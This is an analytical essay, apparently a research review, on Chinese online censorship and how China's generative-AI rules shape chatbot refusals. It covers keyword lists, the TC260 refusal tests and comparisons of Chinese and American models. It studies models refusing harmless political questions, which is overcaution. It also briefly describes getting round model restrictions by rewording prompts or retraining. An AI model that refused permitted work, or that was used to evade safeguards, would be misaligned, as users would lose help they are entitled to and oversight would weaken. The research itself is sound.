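Companies mostly draw up their own lists of banned words. Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata studied what makes two lists alike in *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (2017). Many mobile games censor players' names and chat, and some store their list of banned words inside the app, where researchers can extract it. The three researchers searched 836 games and found 132 lists containing 152,114 different keywords.

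They measured how similar each pair of lists was. Lists were more alike when the games had the same developer (a correlation of 0.17) or publisher (0.15), and these correlations rose to 0.23 and 0.21 in a second sample of 574 games. The correlations between list similarity and a shared city or genre were all close to zero, which counts against the ideas that officials in each city gave local companies their own instructions or that regulators had different rules for different genres. Games that regulators had approved at about the same time had somewhat similar lists in the first sample but not in the second.

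Game companies have to submit their lists to regulators, according to *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), Citizen Lab's own account of the same research. Regulators therefore evidently know about the differences between the lists and accept them.

The correlations are statistically significant but small. A shared developer explains only a little of the similarity between two lists, and some of that may come from programmers copying an old file into a new game. The study is better evidence against a central list than for careful political judgement by each company. Some entries had no political purpose. Several lists blocked the names of competing games, such as *Ragnarok Online*, presumably to stop players from advertising them.

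### Why a firm deletes too much

Chinese platforms are not fined for removing harmless posts. When the state holds one private party responsible for another's speech, the first tends to silence the second to protect itself. The legal scholar Jack Balkin calls this collateral censorship. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, examines when it happens. It happens mainly because an intermediary such as a platform bears the risk of publishing a statement but gets only a small part of the benefit.

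A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let *p* be the probability that a post is illegal, *F* the penalty the platform can expect if it leaves up an illegal post, and *b* what the post earns. The platform does better to delete the post when

*p* × *F* > *b*

Suppose a post earns a platform one yuan in advertising and the expected penalty for carrying an illegal post is 1,000 yuan. The platform should then delete any post with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being illegal. If it had 1,000 posts just above that level, it would delete all of them to remove about one illegal post. An author who valued the post at 100 yuan and faced the same penalty would withhold it only if the chance exceeded 1 in 10. The platform would therefore delete posts that the author would publish, even if both read the law the same way and neither likes it.

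Vague rules like China's make this worse by raising *p* for many harmless posts. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from much of the liability for what users write, and Wu's article is about the limits of that protection. China, by contrast, has given platforms "primary responsibility" for content, a policy discussed in *Platform responsibility with Chinese characteristics*.

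### What holds deletion back

Deleting posts may also drive away annoyed users, which gives a platform a reason to defy the state. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, used leaked Weibo documents to estimate how often Weibo did so. It disobeyed 16% of the government directives in the documents, which Miller attributes to a concern about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. China's fragmented political system made control even harder. The records come from one company and end in 2014, so they don't establish a rate for Chinese platforms in general.

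In *How Allowing a Little Bit of Dissent Helps Control Social Media* (2025), the economist Jessie Liu compared the live-streaming platforms YY, 9158 and Sina Show, using keyword lists that Citizen Lab had downloaded every hour from February 2015 to August 2017. Liu counted the related words each platform added after 30 unforeseeable events, such as the 2015 chemical explosions in Tianjin. YY, by far the largest platform, added the most words on average and did so soonest. Sina Show, the smallest, tended to delay most of its additions by a week.

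*Impact of Market Structure on Regulatory Compliance* (2021), an earlier version of the study, sets out a model that could explain this. Each platform chooses whether to censor straight away. If it does, some of its users leave to try a rival. If it waits, it keeps those users and gains some of the users who leave rivals that censor, but it risks a penalty that grows with the platform's size.

For example, suppose three platforms have 60, 30 and 10 million users, and a tenth of a platform's users leave when it censors, splitting evenly between the other two. If the two larger platforms censor and the smallest refuses, the smallest keeps the 1 million users it would have lost and gains 4.5 million more, a total benefit of more than half its original size. If only the middle platform censored, the largest would benefit by just 7.5 million users, an eighth of its size, and would face the heaviest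 penalty for refusing, so it has the most reason to comply.

Liu's simulations suggest that closing small platforms could reduce censorship overall, because each remaining platform would have more to gain by being the one that waits. The evidence that users leave is weaker. By Liu's estimates from web-traffic rankings, visits to all three platforms fell after events and recovered within five to seven weeks. But YY's traffic didn't begin to fall until about four weeks after an event, which is a long delay if users were reacting to words that YY had mostly banned in the first week.

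Miller and Liu can both be right even though Weibo was very large. A platform worries about users leaving when they can switch to a similar service, and Weibo's users could switch to Tencent.

### Friction: making information costly to reach

Even strict enforcement leaves gaps. A determined user can rephrase a post, try another platform or use a virtual private network (VPN), which bypasses the Great Firewall by sending traffic through a computer abroad. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who worked with King and Pan on the deletion studies, argues that such gaps are not necessarily failures. Her dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), and her book, *Censored* (2018), distinguish punishing people for what they read or write from two quieter methods.

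One of these is friction, which makes information harder to reach without making it unreachable. A page may load slowly, or a search may leave out a relevant article. Unlike fear, which works only if people know about the threat, friction can work on people who never notice it. Most people do not want political news enough to search hard for it, so a small inconvenience is enough to keep them away. The few who make the effort learn more but are cut off from the wider public, and the state avoids the resentment that a harsher policy would cause.

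In an 18-month experiment, Yuyu Chen and David Yang removed the cost of bypassing censorship by giving free VPNs to some of about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). Nearly half of the students given a VPN never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to visit those sites for four months, partly through paid quizzes whose answers were there. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, learned more about politics, and came to trust the Chinese government less.

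Price was therefore only part of the obstacle. The students had grown up without uncensored news and did not know what it would be worth to them. This supports Roberts's claim that a leaky system can be effective, but it also suggests that low demand for such news partly results from censorship. Students at elite universities are not typical, although they might have been expected to be unusually interested in uncensored news.

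Friction can fail when people suddenly have a reason to get around it. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), found that many Instagram users responded by getting VPNs. Most probably wanted only to look at their friends' photographs, but a VPN opens every blocked site. The new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, which China also blocked, and began reading forbidden political pages on Chinese Wikipedia. Unlike the Beijing students, who had free access but no habit to protect, the Instagram users went looking for access because they wanted to keep using a site they already used.

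### Flooding: adding posts

Roberts's other quiet method is flooding, which crowds out unwanted information with approved or distracting content. Many people in China believed that the government paid commentators 50 Chinese cents (about 8 US cents) for each post arguing with its critics. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of some 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts that workers had sent to the office as proof of completed assignments. Government agencies had written 99.3% of them, and the researchers found no sign of a payment per post.

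A random sample of 200 posts contained none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. An estimated 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Another 14% offered praise or suggestions without arguing.

Workers might have sent the office only their most cheerful posts, so King and colleagues downloaded 167,977 posts from the same workers' Weibo accounts. Cheerleading fell to 51% of posts, but argument still made up only 6%. They then looked for similar accounts in 100 counties across China, choosing users who had responded to a county government's posts and had ten or fewer followers. Among these users' posts, 64% were cheerleading and 4% were argument.

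To check that these were government commentators, the researchers sent the account holders private messages asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official name for the work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commentators from Zhanggong and 19% of ordinary users. Only 6.5% of the people contacted replied, but the closeness of the first two figures is reassuring.

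The timing of the posts suggests that they were meant to distract readers. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an email about the incident at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts about topics such as local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream". But the largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came at the Qingming festival, when families tend graves. It may have been a routine patriotic campaign or an effort to prevent unrest, since Qingming has a history of protest. King and colleagues could not establish the purpose of each burst, and they did not measure whether the posts distracted readers.

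Their best-known estimate, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is less certain than their findings about content. They estimated that Zhanggong produced 0.531 posts per internet user, then scaled this up to Jiangxi and then to China. The two steps use different counts of Jiangxi's internet users, roughly 20 million and then 14.68 million. Applying the Zhanggong rate directly to China's 617.58 million users would give about 328 million posts. Both estimates depend on one district being typical of the country.

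The paper estimates that just over half of the fabricated posts went to government websites. The other 212 million went to commercial sites, where they made up roughly 1 in 380 of about 80 billion posts. Such a small share could matter only if the posts came in bursts or focused on the right subjects. Qin, Stromberg and Wu estimate that government-affiliated accounts wrote 4% of Weibo posts about politics and economics, which suggests a larger presence on those subjects, though their figure covers a different set of accounts.

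### Properties of enforcement that can be measured

Researchers can measure the breadth of enforcement separately from its other properties. Breadth is how much harmless material gets caught along with the intended targets. Measuring it requires posts the state would have no reason to remove, such as the praise for anti-corruption policy that King and colleagues submitted in 2013.

Measuring how censorship varies among firms requires running the same test at several companies. Even closely related companies can have lists of censored words that overlap little. Sina Show and 9158 have the same parent company, yet less than 40% of all the words on their two lists combined appeared on both.

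Visibility, meaning whether users can tell that something has been withheld, has declined on Chinese platforms. In 2016, WeChat stopped notifying people when it censored their messages, and some search engines removed their notices about missing results. Researchers can detect hidden censorship only by comparing what different people see, as Zhu and colleagues did with their second account.

Studies measure how quickly a platform censors posts by the time between publication and removal, and their precision is limited by how often they check for deletions. Posts blocked before publication have no deletion time, so a platform that blocks more posts this way may look slower or more tolerant than it is.

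The effort a user needs to get around the limits can be measured in money, time or attempts. In 2015, writers could still keep a post online about three times as long by replacing sensitive words with homophones. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent were checking for such substitutions, and the trick gained writers much less time. Readers also need to know that there is something to look for, which isn't measured by counting clicks or yuan.

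## How state restrictions reach a model, and what follows if the platform findings carry over

A platform is responsible for what its users write, but the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* treat a company that runs a chatbot in China as the producer of the chatbot's output, which makes the company responsible for it. Seven government bodies, including the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the Measures in July 2023.

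Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. These rules are about as vague as the list for platforms. A developer could not tell from them whether a chatbot may help residents write a petition against an incinerator.

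Under Article 17, a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment, and its provider must file with the regulator. The phrase recalls the censors' concern with crowds. It describes the service rather than individual requests, so a chatbot that falls under the article needs a filing even if its users only ask for recipes. Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to that public is exempt.

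A company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which passes the application to the national office, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A product that only passes its users' questions to a model already on file needs a simpler registration. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 such products, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By early 2024, the regulator had approved only 40 models and applications.

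### The test behind the filing

The Measures do not explain how a company can show that its model complies. In February 2024, a national standards committee, TC260, supplied a method in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The committee told companies to assess their own models, or hire someone to do it, and submit the report with their filing. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report.

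The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its listed drafters include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the firms that take the test helped to write it. Both documents list 31 safety risks. Eight come under violations of the core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

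To test refusals, a company builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks. It builds another of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The company then tests the model on at least 300 questions drawn from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones.

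Random sampling makes these limits somewhat stricter than they look. A model that refused exactly 5% of all permitted questions would exceed 15 refusals in more than 40% of samples. At a true rate of 3%, it would do so in about 2% of samples, so a careful company will aim well below the cap.

But the test could also let a lot of political content through. A bank of 500 forbidden questions needs only 60 on the three most political risks: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or social instability. A sample of 300 would contain about 36 of these. A model could answer 15 of them, more than 40%, and still pass if it refused everything else.

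The company also writes the questions. It can fill one bank with requests to overthrow the government and the other with questions about dynasties, and leave out cases like the incinerator petition. Under GB/T 45654-2025's surprisingly liberal rule for such cases, the model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously seek illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. A company could break this rule constantly without failing its own test. However, the regulator also does its own checks. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, on audits in which specialised CAC teams focused on whether models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

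A separate test covers what the model writes when it does answer. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines outputs as what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so a company cannot comply just by adding a filter to an unrestricted model.

It is uncertain how binding the limits on refusals are. In 2024 they were in the main text, but the 2025 standard moved them to an appendix marked "for Reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, also finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese AI firms compete so hard and update their models so quickly. The 95% and 5% figures are best read as targets that the regulator may consult.

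### Enforcement in 2025 and changes in 2026

Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) reported that the regulator announced a three-month campaign in two phases on 30 April 2025. In the first phase, the regulator removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content, closed nearly 3,700 accounts and took action on more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). We can learn little about political censorship from these totals, because the regulator was targeting faked voices, swapped faces and missing labels.

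The regulator's account of the campaign in Beijing, which Pan and Xu quote, is more informative. The model developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web pages. Two other firms, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, made their software more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator did not specify whether this meant that the software let banned material through less often or blocked harmless material less often.

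Penalties rose in 2026. Article 21 of the Measures refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law and other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which has a new article on AI, took effect on 1 January, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Companies face higher fines, and the people directly responsible can now be fined up to 1 million yuan, according to a legal newsletter on Mondaq. This gives the managers who sign a model's safety report a personal reason to be cautious.

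Other changes affect particular products. Rules for AI companions that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July but exclude question-answering services and work assistants, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that a framework published in September extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. If the regulator acts on this framework, developers may also be held responsible for the weights they publish.

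### Three points of entry

The rules can affect a model through its training text, through post-training, or through a serving filter.

| Point of entry | What the rules ask of the company | Present in a downloaded copy? | When the company can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Reject sources with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content and filter the rest | Yes | When it trains a new model |
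| Post-training | Train the model on reviewed safety examples and correct it when it produces illegal content | Yes, unless someone trains it away | With each new version |
| Serving filter | Check users' messages with keywords and other software, and suspend persistent offenders | No | At any time |

The 5% rule for training text applies to whole sources, such as a website or a dataset. If a news site has 1,000 articles and 60 of them contain something on the list of risks, the site exceeds the limit and the company should not use any of it. The model then isn't trained on the other 940 articles either, including any reports on subjects that no other source covers.

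TC260-003 also barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its internet laws. The 2025 standard's chapter on training data omits this clause, though it still requires companies to filter everything they use. Developers may therefore be freer to train on a blocked foreign site, if the site passes the 5% test.

In post-training, people write or label safety examples, and at least one reviewer must approve each example before the model learns from it. GB/T 45654-2025 also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The model may then do well on the questions in the bank but still fail when a user words them differently. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, a comparison from early 2024, Yu notes that DeepSeek had tried to prevent this by having a group of twenty people build its test cases and vary the wording, so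 that users could not easily trick the model.

When a provider discovers illegal output, Article 14 of the Measures requires it not only to stop the output but also to correct the model through further training and report the case.

Serving filters have changed least from those used on Weibo. The standard suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, which a company can use to check both messages and training text. Even a model that runs on a phone needs a keyword library to review its output, and the library must update when the phone goes online. This filter comes with the model but is separate from its weights.

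To tell a filter from a restriction in the weights, researchers can put the same question to a company's Chinese service and to a copy of its model running elsewhere. Yu did this with models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. If only the Chinese service cuts off the conversation, a filter is the likely cause. Differences between two complete answers are harder to interpret. A filter that only blocks text cannot produce them, but the Chinese service may run another version of the model or give it hidden instructions.

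### Seven predictions

If the platform findings carry over, seven things should be true of Chinese-developed models.

1. Refusal rises when the referent, the country or place that a request is about, is China. Posts about crowds on the mainland disappeared from platforms, while posts about a large march in Hong Kong fared no worse than posts about ordinary policy. The natural test is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the place they name. Liu and colleagues also use a fictional setting, which helps to show whether a model is wary of China or unusually relaxed about foreign democracies. Equal refusal rates in all settings would refute the prediction. An equally large gap in models from other countries would leave it standing but remove the reason to connect it with Chinese censorship. Liu and colleagues make a stricter prediction as well, that naming China should matter most when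 the user wants to organise something. A model that refused every request about China, down to train times, would fail this version.

2. Collective-action potential matters more than valence. In the 2013 experiment, platforms censored posts about collective-action events more often, whichever side the posts took. The equivalent test for models crosses the two features. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests to organise against the government, 36% of requests to organise in its favour, 12% of requests to criticise it and 4% of requests to praise it. Organising raises the average from 8% to 38%, while opposing the government raises it only from 20% to 26%. The prediction would fail if valence had the larger effect, or if the model helped with a pro-government rally as readily as with a pro-government essay. The written rules give some reason to expect failure. Article 4 prohibits harming the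 nation's image but does not mention petitions or gatherings, so a developer who trained a model on that list alone might make it more sensitive to criticism than platform censors were.

3. Firms refuse more broadly than the state's own aim requires. Platforms had more to lose from leaving up a banned post than from deleting a harmless one. Liu and colleagues therefore expect models to refuse criticism that involves no organising far more often than comparable requests with no political content. This is a reasonable test for anyone who thinks the state tolerates criticism, but someone who thinks it wants to suppress criticism would see such refusals as exactly what it asked for. Questions that the state has no evident reason to block make a fairer test. Pan and Xu have 30 less-sensitive topics, each of which they checked on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. If Chinese models answered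 such questions as readily as other models do, the prediction would fail. Platforms had no limit on mistaken deletions comparable to the 5% cap, so their record may be a poor guide here.

4. Developers differ. Chinese games and live-streaming services used strikingly different lists of banned words, and AI developers likewise build their own keyword libraries and question banks. Overall refusal rates are not enough to test this. If two models each refused 30 of 100 questions, they might refuse the same 30, or they might share only about nine, the number expected by chance if their choices were unrelated. The prediction would fail if models of similar ability refused nearly the same questions. It applies to the firms that train models, since hundreds of registered products simply use another company's model and should inherit its limits.

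5. Constraints act as friction. Most people in China did not try hard to get around the Great Firewall, though some could. A model's restrictions should therefore stop a user's first attempt much more often than a determined effort with new wording, another language or a downloaded copy. For example, if each rewording had an independent 30% chance of working, a user who tried three would succeed about 66% of the time. The prediction would fail if reworded requests did no better than the originals. TC260-003 made repeated attempts riskier by telling companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets companies choose the number. An experiment on a model can measure how many attempts are necessary, but only a study of users can show how many people give up.

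6. Approved answers partly replace refusals. On social media, the government added cheerful posts as well as deleting unwelcome ones. The tests for models give developers a further reason to do something similar. Take a permitted question about China's political system. If the model refuses, that counts against the 5% cap. If it gives a frank account of one-party rule, the answer may count as harming the nation's image. An official-line answer is safe on both tests, and so perhaps is a deflection, since the standard does not define refusal. Suppose an old model refuses 40 of 100 questions, gives the official line on 20 and answers 40 fully, while its successor refuses 10, gives the official line on 50 and still answers 40 fully. The refusal rate has fallen by three quarters, but users have learned nothing more. If full answers had risen to 70 instead, the prediction would have failed.

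7. New sensitive events are handled late unless companies update their filters. Weibo was sometimes weeks late with a new story, but it could then go back and delete old posts. A model's weights do not change after release, so the quickest remedy is a new keyword. In the first days after an event, a Chinese service should therefore be more willing to discuss it than it is later, and a downloaded copy should not change at all. Researchers would need to supply a news report and ask for a summary, because a model without web access knows nothing about events after its training. The prediction would fail if services restricted new events from the first hours as strictly as comparable old ones. It would also fail if copies of a model from before the event did so, which would suggest that post-training had taught the model to recognise a kind of event and not just a list of names.

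### Rival explanations

General caution could produce some of these patterns without any political censorship. A developer that fears bad publicity may train its model to refuse anything delicate, whether the subject is protest, drugs or suicide. Such a model would refuse many political requests, but caution alone would not make it treat Dalian differently from Calgary. Liu and colleagues also compare political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. If general caution explains the difference between Chinese and American models, the gap should be about as large on both kinds of request. Similar severity is hard to judge, however, because there is no common scale for a request about a banned demonstration and a request about a dangerous drug.

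A model may also lack the ability to help. Weak models write poor petitions and make up facts they lack. Minimal pairs control for much of this, because a model that can plan a petition in Ottawa has most of the skills to plan one in Xiamen. It might still be less accurate about Chinese procedures, so a vague answer about Xiamen is weaker evidence than an open refusal. A researcher can separately ask the model to sort requests into criticism and organising. If it sorts them correctly but refuses both, an inability to distinguish them does not explain the refusals.

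Market demand could matter too. Chinese customers may want a chatbot for homework and office work and have little interest in discussing politics with it, so developers may put their effort into other things. Pan and Xu reason that differences in demand should affect less-sensitive questions as well as sensitive ones, so they compare the two. This comparison can rule out a general difference in quality or taste, but it is less able to rule out that customers specifically dislike political risk. A bank that buys a customer-service chatbot may not want it to discuss Tiananmen, even if no regulator ever contacts the developer. In China, though, the bank's caution is probably partly due to the state, so demand and censorship are hard to separate.

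Censored training text is perhaps the most serious rival explanation. If gaps in the text were the main cause, a model should do worse in Chinese than in English, and foreign models trained on the same Chinese text should have the same gaps. Pan and Xu therefore compare each model's refusals in the two languages. But a model can transfer what it learned in one language to another, so the comparison may miss part of the effect. A more direct check is to put the missing facts in the prompt. A model that only lacked the facts should then be able to summarise them, while a model with a restriction may still refuse.

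Even if censored text explained a great deal, the state would still have shaped the model, but only through the first point of entry, and the developer's role would be different. For the same reason, an experiment that varies only a city's name can show that a model responds to the name, but not how it came to do so. Liu and colleagues add that models from different countries differ in training data, design and developers' choices as well as regulation, so comparing Chinese with American models cannot isolate the effect of regulation.

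### Posts about protests are not requests to organise them

The second prediction depends on an imperfect analogy. In their 2013 study, King, Pan and Roberts counted a post towards collective action if it discussed a riot, even if the poster wanted the police to end the riot. In the experiments on models, researchers instead ask for help organising an activity that has yet to take place.

A request can concern a collective-action event without helping anyone organise, as in "Summarise the reports on the 2011 riots in Zengcheng". It can also help people organise something other than a protest, as in "Write an invitation to a residents' meeting about a new bus stop". The deletion figures are directly relevant to the Zengcheng request but of little use for the invitation, because the researchers did not measure what platforms did with posts that organised something harmless.

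The platform study and the test that Liu and colleagues propose also differ in who supports the government. In the platform study, a supportive post about a protest typically took the government's side against the crowd, whereas in the proposed test the crowd itself supports the government. Both cases combine collective action with support for the government, but a censor could easily want to delete news of an opposition protest, whatever its slant, and have no objection to a patriotic rally.

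If rulers censor platforms because they fear coordination, a direct request for help organising ought to worry them more than a comment on a past riot. But a post can immediately tell thousands of people that a crowd has formed, while a chatbot's draft invitation reaches one person, who may never send it. The theory therefore gives reasons to expect both more and less resistance from models than from platforms. A fair test of whether the 2013 result carries over would include both questions about past protests and requests to organise, and would report the two separately.

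## Do Chinese models refuse more political questions?

Most early research on political refusals by Chinese models used requests for information rather than for help with organising. In June 2023 Pan and Xu wrote 145 such questions about Chinese politics, all beginning "Please tell me about". They took 14 of the subjects, including Ai Weiwei, the Inner Mongolia protests and the Zengcheng riots, from the platform studies by King, Pan and Roberts. The rest came from Human Rights Watch reports on China and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015.

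Pan and Xu put the questions to four Chinese and five American models. They aimed to ask each model the full list in 100 separate conversations, reshuffling the questions each time, but got fewer from Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot. They classified short replies with phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" as refusals. The results matched human readers' judgments more than 90% of the time, but this method misses long deflections and counts honest admissions of ignorance as refusals.

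| Model | Date | Developer's country | Refused, in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | 2023 | United States | 3% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | United States | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | United States | 1% | Not measured |
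| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | United States | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | United States | 0% | 8% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. But the American models all derive from the work of two companies, OpenAI and Meta, so the table compares only six developers. If refusal had nothing to do with country, those two companies would still have the two lowest rates by chance one time in 15. Pan and Xu's significance tests do not account for the small number of developers, because they treat the questions as the sample. The tests are good evidence that BaiChuan would refuse more often than GPT-3.5 on other questions of this kind, but not that a fifth Chinese developer's model would. Better evidence on that comes from *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which screened 46 models from 28 laboratories and found that refusals specific to sensitive Chinese subjects were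 concentrated in Chinese models.

### Wrong answers

Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. The key facts about Gao Yu, for example, were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccurate answer.

Refutation disputes the question. Asked about "the pro-democracy activist Wei Jingsheng", one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist, and added that everyone should obey the law and protect social stability. Avoidance omits the important part, as in the answer on internet censorship that did not mention the Great Firewall. Fabrication gives false information, as in the answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist and connected him with nuclear weapons technology. The question had introduced Liu as a Nobel Peace Prize winner, so even a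 model with no other information about him had reason to give a better answer.

The two countries' models differ less clearly in accuracy than in refusal, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM had slightly lower error rates than GPT-4. BaiChuan's low rate may be misleading because it refused most questions and so had few chances to get one wrong. If the percentages are of all replies, including refusals, BaiChuan was completely wrong in about a fifth of the answers it attempted and DeepSeek in about a third. Pan and Xu's accuracy scores agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, so differences of two or three points mean little.

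### The subjects that models discussed freely

The Chinese models' refusal rates were much closer to those of the American models on the 30 less sensitive questions, which covered subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Answer length fits this pattern, although Pan and Xu's main comparison of lengths is weak evidence. Excluding refusals, the Chinese models wrote shorter answers on average, but mostly because GPT-4o's answers were nearly 1,000 characters long. DeepSeek's answers were roughly 400 characters, about as long as GPT-4's.

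It is more informative to compare the length of each model's answers on the less sensitive questions with its length on the full set. DeepSeek averaged about 590 characters on the less sensitive questions and about 30% less on the full set. The drop was 20 to 25% for BaiChuan and Ernie Bot, at most 12% for the American models, and about 2% for ChatGLM. A model can write more about Mao Zedong than about a village protest, but the American models were asked about the same subjects.

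BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, followed by ethnic minorities and then protests and associations. It rarely refused questions about leaders, policies or historical events, and the other Chinese models showed much the same pattern. This pattern does not show whether the models restrict discussion of crowds or of challenges to Party rule, because Tiananmen and several other democracy movements involved both.

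Questions about freedom of expression, many of them about censorship, ranked fairly low. In 2011, by contrast, platforms deleted a large share of posts criticising the censors. These findings are compatible because someone can ask about censorship, for example what the Great Firewall is, without criticising the censors.

Restrictions can also block questions that are hardly political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao may have been the reason.

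### A broader set of questions

Pan and Xu chose most of their subjects because China censors or represses them, so DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate does not apply to political questions in general. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used a more general list. They asked 14 models from 2024 to "Tell me about" 2,371 internationally known politicians, activists, diplomats, soldiers and political scientists, in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals.

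Two of the three Chinese models, DeepSeek V2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, refused more often when asked about people from China. The two Russian models, GigaChat Max Preview and YandexGPT 4 Lite, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and their refusal rates were also very high in Russian. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, son of the former American president, YandexGPT replied that there were many websites on the subject and linked to a search engine.

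The Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused most often in Arabic rather than in their home language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese. If developers restrict models mainly to control what a domestic audience reads, the Russian results fit that aim better than the Chinese ones.

The third Chinese model, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, running ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, rarely refused, even about Chinese figures. It more often left things out. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model didn't mention an achievement or accusation that at least 80% of the models reported, so a mostly Western group of models set the standard for what belongs in an answer. For accusations of international crimes, the models reached that 80% threshold for only nine of the 57 people born in China. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also less than half as long as Qwen's, so it would have omitted more on any subject.

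Some of the refusals had nothing to do with politics. When the researchers misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, Mistral Large replied that it could rely only on its training data, and the classification software counted this as a refusal. False answers did not count as refusals. Pan and Xu would have counted an answer calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist as an error, but Noels and colleagues would have set it aside as a hallucination.

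### A study that found no effect of country

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, concluded that refusals do not vary with the country a prompt is about, which seems to contradict Noels and colleagues. They collected 3,600 prompts, half of which came from tweets that Twitter had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. The other half came from a list of prompts about subjects sensitive in China, which a DeepSeek model rewrote to be about the United States, France, China, Russia, Italy or Israel.

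The paper's own results show that the country in the prompt made a difference. Taken together, the seven models complied most often when the rewritten prompts concerned the United States or France and refused most often when they concerned China or Russia, differences the paper reports as statistically significant. Each model's general tendency stayed much the same across countries, so a model that often complied for one country often complied for the others too.

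Combining the models' results would also hide an effect limited to Chinese models. If one model refused 30 percentage points more often when a prompt concerned China and the other six made no distinction, the average difference would be only about four points. Qwen 2.5 32B, from September 2024, was the only model in the study that a Chinese company had built from scratch. The paper gives an example in which it refused a prompt about China but answered one about France. The study's "DeepSeek R1", from January 2025, is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with further training on answers from DeepSeek's own model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that models made this way do not always keep DeepSeek's censorship.

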